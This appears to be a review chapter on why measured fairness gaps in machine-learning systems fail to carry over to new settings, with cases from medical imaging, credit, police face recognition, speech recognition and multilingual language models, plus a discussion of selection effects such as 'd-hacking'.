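A search through many candidate groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, demonstrated this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. They tested it on 115 questions from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and checked whether 34 properties of the questions were related to its errors. In the half of the data used for the search, 20 of these properties had a gap in error rate of at least 10 percentage points.

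Only one of the 20 passed a standard significance test, and with 34 properties we would expect one or two to pass by chance. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. The gap for the one that had passed shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions. An existing search tool found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. Without a check on new data, an auditor could easily have reported these groups as weaknesses of the model.

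*SubROC* (2025) builds such a check into its search. It looks for groups in one part of the data and tests them in another, comparing each with 1,000 random sets of the same size and the same mix of labels. Matching the mix prevents it from flagging a group only because a disease is more common there. It then corrects for the number of groups tested.

Strict checks also miss real gaps. In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 examples, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues propose confirmed a true difference of 15 points in less than 10% of cases. It reached about 80% only when the difference was roughly 36 to 47 points. Bissoto and colleagues could confirm many smaller gaps because they had more than 22,000 test images. Each simulated group also contained about half of the examples, whereas a group that makes up 5% of a sample of 160 has only eight members.

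## Why fairness achieved in one setting can be lost in another

Checking a gap between groups on new data guards against gaps that exist only by chance. But if the new data come from the same source as the old, the result is weak evidence about other places. The rule given earlier for a changing mix of people assumes that each group's error rate, and therefore the gap between groups, stays the same. Error rates can change at a new hospital, and one group's may change more than another's.

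Let $R_g^{\text{home}}$ be group $g$'s error rate where developers trained and tested the model, and $R_g^{\text{new}}$ its error rate at a new site. The gap between groups 1 and 2 at the new site is

$$R_1^{\text{new}}-R_2^{\text{new}}=\big(R_1^{\text{home}}-R_2^{\text{home}}\big)+\big(R_1^{\text{new}}-R_1^{\text{home}}\big)-\big(R_2^{\text{new}}-R_2^{\text{home}}\big)$$

The new gap is therefore the old gap plus the difference between the two groups' changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, applied this formula to a model that recognises chest X-rays with no sign of disease. They trained it on X-rays from Stanford in California and tested it on X-rays from Boston. The error that matters most here is calling an ill person healthy. In the Stanford data, women's rate for this error was 0.1 percentage points below men's, a difference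 that was not significant. In Boston, women's rate was 3.9 points higher than it had been at Stanford and men's was 0.8 points higher, and Yang and colleagues report a new gap of 3.2 points. (The rounded figures add up to 3.0, a difference they do not explain.)

Among 1,000 ill women, the model would wrongly label 39 more as healthy in Boston than at Stanford, compared with 8 more among 1,000 ill men. Closing the gap at Stanford changes only the first term of the formula. If its error rates changed by the same amounts, a model that favoured women by 3.1 percentage points at Stanford would have no gap in Boston.

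### Boston's X-ray models at other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), the published version of the study, tests this pattern. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four tasks (recognising an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no disease) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race). For each combination of task and attribute, they used six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random seeds per setting.

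One method was ordinary training. The other five were corrective:

- resampling to balance the groups
- group DRO
- adversarial removal, in which a second network learns to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal representation, while training adjusts the first network to make that prediction fail
- a version of adversarial removal that takes the diagnosis into account
- averaging the model's parameters over the course of training, a general aid to accuracy on new data.

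The corrections worked well in the setting where the models were trained. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that the model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close that gap at a similar AUROC. However, among models that recognised healthy X-rays, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences between groups in how reliable their predicted probabilities were.

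Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less consistent. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere.

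| Correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Weakly positive (below 0.5) | 3 |
| More strongly positive | 8 |

For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98, so a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would have picked one of the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A small gap in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere for half the pairings of condition and patient grouping, and a poor or misleading one for the other half.

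The 16 results are not equally informative. Of the other collections, only Stanford's records race, so the eight combinations involving race test transfer to a single hospital. The remaining combinations pool several collections, so a gap between age groups may partly reflect which hospital the patients attended. People aged 80 or over make up 22.6% of the Spanish collection but only 0.9% of the two from Maryland.

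### Kinds of shift and how to tell them apart

The hospitals differed in many ways at once, so Yang and colleagues could not say which difference opened a given gap. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, provide a way to investigate this. They distinguish three basic kinds of shift:

- A *demographic shift* changes the population, for example by bringing in older patients.
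- A *label shift* changes how common a condition is among similar people, or how doctors decide on the label.
- A *covariate shift* changes what the inputs look like for similar people with the same condition, for example because the clinic uses a different camera or sees the disease at a later stage.

A *compound shift* combines two or more of these shifts, often through a single cause that nobody recorded. For example, a new scanner might produce different images and also be used for patients who previously had no access to scans. Those patients may be healthier or sicker than the others.

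Simple comparisons can confuse one kind of shift with another. Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients over 65 and 5% of younger patients at each of two clinics. If 30% of patients at the first clinic and 60% at the second are over 65, the disease affects 9.5% of patients at the first and 14% at the second. The overall rates differ only because a larger share of the second clinic's patients are over 65.

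Schrouff and colleagues separate such effects in three steps:

1. Draw a diagram of which variables influence which. For skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence the photograph.
2. For each variable, weight the cases so that everything that influences it has the same distribution at both sites. The weights come from a classifier that predicts the site from those influences.
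3. Compare the weighted averages. A significant difference suggests that the site affects this variable directly.

Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the researchers compare a trained model's outputs. On random splits of the same data, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They also detected a shift that the researchers had created by removing younger patients with one condition. But the method needs some labelled cases from the new site and assumes that the diagram is correct. With few cases, the tests can miss a real shift, so a non-significant result does not show that a variable is stable.

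### Skin conditions and intensive care

The first application was a model that sorts skin problems into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points in the American test data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

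The tests found all three kinds of shift. The median age was 40 in the American data and 44 in the Colombian data. After adjustment for age and sex, three of the conditions differed in frequency. The images also differed. For example, among women over 65 with one common benign growth, the median case had three photographs in the American data and five in the Colombian data, though this comparison covers only 79 cases.

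The second application shows that a shift can occur within one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between men and women rose from 1 point to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but comparing only its size would miss that patients aged 45–64 were among the worse-served groups in the general units and among the better-served in the cardiac units.

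Here the tests detected direct effects on patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments. They detected no direct effect on laboratory results and vital signs, or on length of stay, after adjustment for the other variables. The reason for admission, which the model did not have, is a likely common cause.

### Why the wrong correction can widen a gap

Schrouff and colleagues then tried to correct the intensive-care model by adjusting its predictions to meet *equalised odds*, which requires that groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

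| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds gap between age groups | | almost 0 | 5 points | 16 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

Fairness is probably lost partly because the advantage shifts from one age group to another between units. A correction that favours patients aged 45–64 offsets their disadvantage in the general units but adds to their existing advantage in the cardiac units.

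Other corrections depend on assumptions that a compound shift violates. If only the frequency of a disease has changed, developers can estimate the new frequency from unlabelled cases and move the decision threshold. That estimate assumes that the disease still looks the same, so a new camera could make it wrong. If only some inputs have changed, developers can drop the unstable ones. Dropping them does not correct for a change in the frequency of the disease, and in the intensive-care example it would have left no usable variables.

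Retraining on data from the new site does not fully solve the problem either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* used data from US Veterans Health Administration patients to test an existing model that predicts prolonged opioid use. Retraining improved AUROC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients with previous opioid exposure and patients with severe additional illnesses.

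### When fairness does carry over

Fairness can carry over to a new setting if the chosen measure is unaffected by what changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies what happens when a condition becomes more or less common within a group but cases look the same as before. It proves that equalised odds, which requires equal true and false positive rates across groups, then carries over exactly. Each rate is calculated only among people with the same true answer, so it doesn't change when the number of those people does.

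*Demographic parity*, which requires that groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, generally does not. If a share $\pi_g$ of group $g$ has the condition, the share with a positive prediction is

$$\pi_g\,\text{TPR}_g+(1-\pi_g)\,\text{FPR}_g$$

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups, and 20% of each group has the condition. The model flags 24% of each group. If 40% of the second group later has the condition and these rates stay the same, the model flags 38% of that group.

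| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 20% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Receive a positive prediction | 24% | 38% |
| Positive predictions that are correct | 67% | 84% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 12% | 14% |

Whether a model is still fair after the population changes depends on which measure of fairness people care about. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after the change, unless the changes in the two groups happen to balance. Developers who need demographic parity would have to reset the thresholds for the new population.

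The table below combines these results with the conditions that Schrouff and colleagues give.

| What changes at the new site | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | Carries over | Carries over |
| Only how common the condition is within groups | Usually lost | Carries over |
| What cases look like within a group and condition | May be lost | May be lost |

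Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) confirmed the middle row experimentally in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* They trained a model so that, among people with the same true answer, its internal representation had nearly the same distribution in both groups. They then made the positive answer progressively rarer in one group. The equalised-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, while the difference in the rate of positive predictions grew from 0.01 to 0.32. They created this shift by discarding examples, so it was purer than most real ones. In practice, fairness is most likely to last at a site that keeps the same equipment and referral patterns while a disease becomes more or less common.

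### Removing demographic information

Developers who can't predict the shift might still choose a model that is less sensitive to it. A network can use signs of a patient's age, sex or race in an X-ray as a *demographic shortcut*. If most older patients at the training hospital have enlarged hearts, signs of age will raise the network's predicted probability of an enlarged heart, even at a hospital where the association is weaker.

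Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information a model held by freezing its internal representation and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from it. Models that encoded more of this information had larger fairness gaps in Boston. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy X-rays and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lungs. These correlations don't prove that the models used the information, because a network can encode a patient's age without basing its diagnosis on it.

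Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should choose using only the Boston data. They kept the models with a satisfactory AUROC, applied eight selection rules, and compared each choice with the model that was fairest at the new site. Across 42 combinations of site, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, adversarial removal had the smallest average gap at new sites.

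This advantage is an average and does not guarantee a fair result at any one hospital. The p-values, some below $10^{-90}$, also overstate the evidence. The test the researchers used can't produce values that small when comparing 42 results with 42 others, so the reported values probably come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same results.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) explains when removing information about a patient's group can make a model more accurate. If the group gives extra information about the diagnosis at the site where the model was trained, removing it makes predictions there less accurate. If it gives none, a model trained in the ordinary way should ignore it anyway. Removal can therefore improve accuracy only if the association between group and diagnosis changes at the new site.

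Adversarial removal of group information was tested on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. One group's training data was biased by discarding cases, altering images or changing labels, and the models were then tested on unbiased data. Adversarial removal beat ordinary training only when the images had been altered and the groups were easy to tell apart. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal substantially lowered accuracy for both, probably because the signs of group membership overlapped with the signs of disease.

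Networks can usually identify age, sex and race from chest X-rays, which may be one reason removal did well in the study by Yang and colleagues. The two studies also differed in that Jones and colleagues measured each group's accuracy, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the gap between groups, which can shrink when the better-served group does worse.

Removing group information from a model's representation can even create a gap between groups. Parikh and colleagues compare *marginal* alignment, which gives the representation the same distribution in every group, with *class-conditional* alignment, which requires this only among people with the same true answer. Marginal alignment forces the model to give positive predictions at the same rate in every group, even if the true rates differ. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, the two groups' error rates must then add up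 to at least 20 percentage points.

| | AUROC | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch census data, ordinary training | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census data, marginal alignment | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census data, class-conditional alignment | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Fluid in the lungs on X-rays, ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Fluid in the lungs on X-rays, marginal alignment | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Fluid in the lungs on X-rays, class-conditional alignment | 0.83 | 0.02 |

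Marginal alignment was harmful in the census data but halved the gap in the X-ray task. One reason may be that it only partly succeeded on the X-rays, where a classifier could still recover the patient's sex, though its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.62. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier attempts to remove demographic information also worked because they reduced it without eliminating it. Class-conditional alignment did at least as well in both tasks, but it made the X-ray model's probabilities less consistent between men and women.

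In a third study, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the demographic information that a simple linear classifier could read from the representations of chest X-rays. This reduced age-related gaps in underdiagnosis within the dataset they used, but they did not test new sites.

### Mortgages and incomes

The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall trained four kinds of model to give men and women similar rates of positive predictions. Using mortgage data from the Boston area, they trained and tested the models on Suffolk County, then applied them to a more rural part of the region. They also trained and tested models to predict income in California, then applied them to Tennessee. The table gives the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points.

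| Model | Mortgages, Suffolk County | Mortgages, rural area | Income, California | Income, Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

The gap widened in all eight cases, and in both tasks the model that was fairest in the original area was not the fairest in the new one. In the mortgage task, all four models were more accurate in the rural area than in Suffolk County, so a lender who monitored only accuracy would have had no warning that the gap had widened.

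The Suffolk County figures are imprecise. The reported accuracies are consistent with a test of only 127 people. If half were men and half women, and the model approved nine in ten, the gap between men's and women's approval rates would have a standard error of about 5 points. Chance could explain most of the differences between models in their original setting, but could hardly explain the rise to 30.6 points.

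*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) also predicted income from US census data and tested the models on states left out of training. Two standard methods for enforcing equalised odds exceeded the intended limit on unfairness in all of those states. A method designed to keep unfairness stable as the population changes came closest to the limit, with similar or better accuracy. Another method, Shifty, had the lowest unfairness but lost much of its accuracy. Fairness can therefore carry over between states, though some methods achieve this only by making the model much less useful.

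### Selecting a model to pass a discrimination test

Black and colleagues focus mainly on the legal consequences. They define *d-hacking*, short for discrimination hacking, as selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample when that fairness does not hold in use. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data in many ways until a result is statistically significant. A company can d-hack deliberately, or by accident when it compares many models and keeps the best.

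Suppose ten models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap has an independent standard error of 4 points. The smallest of the ten measurements will average about 4 points, so a company that picks that model will report less than half its true gap. If the company tests all the models on the same people, the errors will be similar and the effect smaller.

Black and colleagues showed the risk by randomly dividing the mortgage data into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression had the largest average gap between men and women, at 20.1 points, about twice that of the other models. But in one division its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four models, so a lender that reported only that division could present the least fair kind of model as the fairest. In a German credit dataset, logistic regression's gap was 9.2 points on average and 0.8 in its best division.

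Fairness achieved in one setting is easily lost in another when samples are small. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 1,000 cases from a dataset on home-equity credit, trained a model, measured its fairness, and repeated this 10,000 times. The measurements varied widely, although every sample came from the same source. A deliberately pessimistic estimate, which allowed for small changes in the data, usually exceeded the true level of unfairness, making it a safer basis for claims about fairness.

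US courts already check whether statistics are reliable, but mostly when someone alleges discrimination. The complainant typically has to show a disparity that is large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. Black and colleagues argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny. They recommend that companies report confidence intervals for fairness, record every analysis they try, and commit to a testing procedure in advance.

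The law can also encourage the kind of search that leads to d-hacking. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should search for a suitable alternative themselves, because a complainant can win by pointing to one.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested whether searching for less discriminatory models has lasting benefits. In census data on income, the chosen models had significantly lower disparities on held-out data with every model type and search method tested. Elsewhere, the searches produced no significant reduction. Even when searching reduced disparities overall, it could reject the model that later proved to have the lowest disparity. The paper therefore cautions against punishing a company merely for rejecting a model that turned out to be fairer.

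Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when a company can stop searching for a less discriminatory model. As the company retrains its model, the rule gives a high-probability upper limit on how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. The company could use this limit to show a court that more searching was unlikely to help. But the limit concerns what retraining can achieve, so a lender that moves into a new region would still have to measure the disparity among its new applicants.

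## What happened when deployed systems left their specified domain

Researchers, government laboratories and police inspectors have studied how several kinds of system performed on people, or in conditions, that the developers' tests barely covered. They seldom had access to the training data, so they could usually identify which groups got worse results with more confidence than they could explain why.

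### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google built a neural network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Google trained it mainly on photographs taken in the United States and India. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry worked with Google to try the network in the national screening programme.

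Researchers first tested the network on 25,326 photographs of Thai patients from that programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports that the network caught 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. The test included only *gradable* photographs, meaning those clear enough to judge, so it left out the unusable ones that clinics also take.

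For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Most clinics had no room that nurses could darken, so patients' pupils stayed narrow and many eye images came out dim. The system does not grade images below a set quality, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of the 1,838 it received. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

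Suppose 1,000 patients with the disease have one photograph each, and the system rejects 21% of them at random. If it catches 97% of the rest, it finds 766 cases, misses 24 and gives no answer for 210. If half of those 210 patients never make the second trip, 129 cases go undetected, over four times the 30 expected from the 97% test result.

Patients at clinics with poor lighting and patients who could not easily travel were the most exposed to this. The fieldwork was not designed to compare error rates by age or sex, so it is not evidence of a gap between such groups. It does support the view that the requirements were underspecified, because the developers had specified accuracy on usable images, while the programme needed an answer for every patient.

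The same network is also the best example here of a system that kept its accuracy in a new population. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues followed its use in primary care from December 2018 to March 2020. Among 7,651 patients, its accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It caught 91.4% of those cases, while the regional specialists who checked each image caught 84.8%. The network and the specialists had almost the same specificity.

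Three things probably helped. The researchers had already tested the network on photographs from the same programme, so they knew it could recognise the disease in Thai patients. The quality check kept out many images unlike those the network had learned from. The specialists' review protected patients from the network's mistakes, although it could not make the network more accurate. Nobody tested these safeguards one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown. They also had a drawback, since the programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease.

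### Face analysis from 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that classified the person in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested these products on 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table gives the error rates.

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
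|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two widely used face benchmarks of the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other). Errors on a small group barely change an average, so these benchmarks could easily have hidden high error rates on darker-skinned people. But the companies that built the systems had not published their training data, so it remains unproven that undersampling in training caused those errors.

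*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had updated their products. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Most of the original gap was therefore avoidable with the technology of the time. However, the companies knew what the second test would look like. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

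Border agencies and police forces want software that recognises a person, which is a different task from classifying sex. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition software that companies submit. In 2019, it reported that most of the algorithms it had examined performed differently across demographic groups. When the software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that the training data matter, although developers in different countries may also differ in other ways.

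*FRTE Demographics*, NIST's current results page, distinguishes two kinds of error with different causes. A *false negative* is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. False negatives depend heavily on image quality and can occur when a camera underexposes dark skin or sits at the wrong height for a very tall traveller. A *false positive* is a match between two different people, and it occurs even with excellent photographs. Software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. If one group's scores run higher than another's, a shared threshold produces more false matches in that group. NIST names under-representation in the training images as one possible reason.

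The top-performing system of March 2025 had 358 times as many false matches among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the Federation of American Scientists. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) reported that the ranking of the best systems had changed but the disparities remained.

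The figure of 358 compares extremes among dozens of groups, and both rates may be tiny. Whether that matters depends on how many faces the software searches. If a search consists of $N$ separate comparisons with people from the same group, and each has a false match rate of FMR, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N$$

If one group has a false match rate of one in ten million and another has a rate 358 times that, about one in 28,000, a comparison of two passport photographs will almost never produce a false match in either group. But in a search through 20,000 people of the same group, the probability of a false match is 0.2% for the first group and 51% for the second. NIST warns that this calculation doesn't apply to some search algorithms because they work differently, and that their errors can only be measured by testing them directly.

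### Searching police photographs in the UK

Britain's Police National Database contains about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Its face search is meant to identify an unknown person after an incident, using images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month and must treat a result as a lead, not as evidence, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

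In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested Cognitec's facial recognition software with photographs of 401 volunteers. It searched a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. With no minimum similarity score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then searched for people who were not in the database, so any match was false.

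| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

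At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was also 3.0% for Asian women and 5.3% for Asian men. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. An audit by sex alone would have found 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, missing most of the problem for Black women.

The false match rate for Black women at this threshold is clearly high, with a standard error of 2.6 points. It is uncertain whether that rate is about 100 times the rate for white women, as news reports have said. The rate for all white volunteers was 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, which is what a single false match would produce.

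A strict threshold removes the false matches, but the software then finds people from some groups less often than others. At 0.90, it found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers in the database, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers.

The person harmed by a false match is usually someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match if police searched for members of each group in proportion to their arrests. The table compares those estimates, at a threshold of 0.70, with each group's share of arrests.

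| | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches. The National Physical Laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic mix of false matches more than the algorithm's bias does. But even when the mix of searches follows the arrest figures, Black women's share of the false matches is about nine times their share of the searches, while white men's share of the false matches is less than half their share of the searches.

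The evidence suggests that the cause was a shared threshold applied to groups whose scores differ, much as in the comparison of chest X-ray models described earlier. The scientists balanced the database, so an imbalance there can't be the cause. Blurred images are an unlikely cause because the photographs were mostly good. Cognitec's training data may have under-represented some groups, but the test did not examine that data. The photographs were much clearer than a typical frame from a security camera, so the group error rates in real searches are still unknown.

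Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. They raised the threshold but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads, according to internal documents reported in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been correct and others false, but the documents don't show how many of each.

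The Home Office would not tell the journalists which threshold police now use. But according to its summary, at the operational setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. At those thresholds, at least one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database gave a false match.

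In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that officers' review of facial recognition results was an unreliable safeguard, although the official defence is that trained officers review every result. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to corroborate one before acting. Officers had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. According to CaraComp's report on the inspection, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match.

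It is unclear how many people these errors have harmed. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database's face searches, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey obtained. A committee of the UK Parliament has since relayed allegations that police wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after facial recognition misidentified them.

The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has instead bought an algorithm from another company, Idemia, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on the same volunteers. The Home Office says that police can use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. That is a real improvement,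 but a test with 60 Black women can't rule out a small gap. If none of the 60 had a false match, the true proportion affected could still be nearly 5%. The parliamentary committee has asked whether forces outside the pilot still use the old software.

Live facial recognition, a separate use, compares passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds examined. The Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from 3.1 million images, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, and eight of them involved Black or other ethnic-minority people. If half the people who passed the cameras belonged to those groups, eight or more of the ten alerts would involve them about 5% of the time by chance alone. The count suggests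 a gap between groups, but ten alerts are too few to measure it.

### Speech recognition across dialects

Commercial speech recognition turns speech into text for dictation, captions and voice assistants, and its makers offer it to English speakers in general. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They measured the word error rate,

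$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the software substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words that the person said.

The five speech recognition systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate was highest for Black men, at 41%. These averages understate the practical difference, because a transcript with at least half its words wrong is nearly useless. The systems produced transcripts that poor for 23% of the recordings of Black speakers and fewer than 2% of those of white speakers.

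A speech recogniser can fail because it assigns a low probability to a speaker's words and grammar, or because it misidentifies the sounds. To separate these causes, Koenecke and colleagues compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The gap in error rates was just as large in relative terms, so the main problem was how the systems processed sound. Errors also rose with the number of features of African American English in a recording. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too little speech from Black Americans, which fits these results, but the companies' data were not public.

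OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of recordings from the web, far more than earlier systems had used. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common in transcripts of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. These speakers pause for longer, and recordings with longer silences had more inventions, though the study did not establish that the silences caused them. A test set of fluent speech would have revealed little of this problem.

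More data and better average performance have not removed the older gap either. The speech recogniser that Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned in 2026 still did worst on Black speakers, though it was a research system, not a commercial product. Its results also depended on the random seed, so a single test of a new product would be weak evidence that the gap has closed.

### Language models, dialects and patients

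Companies offer chatbots to almost anyone who can type, so a chatbot's specified domain is hard to state. Developers test chatbots mostly on carefully written questions, often in English. Whether the model still does the task for people who write differently is a separate question from whether its safeguards still work.

The clearest comparison of accuracy across languages is *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 36 language models on the same 11,829 exam questions in each of 29 languages. Scores were up to 24.3 points lower in languages with little training data. Scarce data is the obvious explanation, but imperfect translation of the questions could account for part of the gap.

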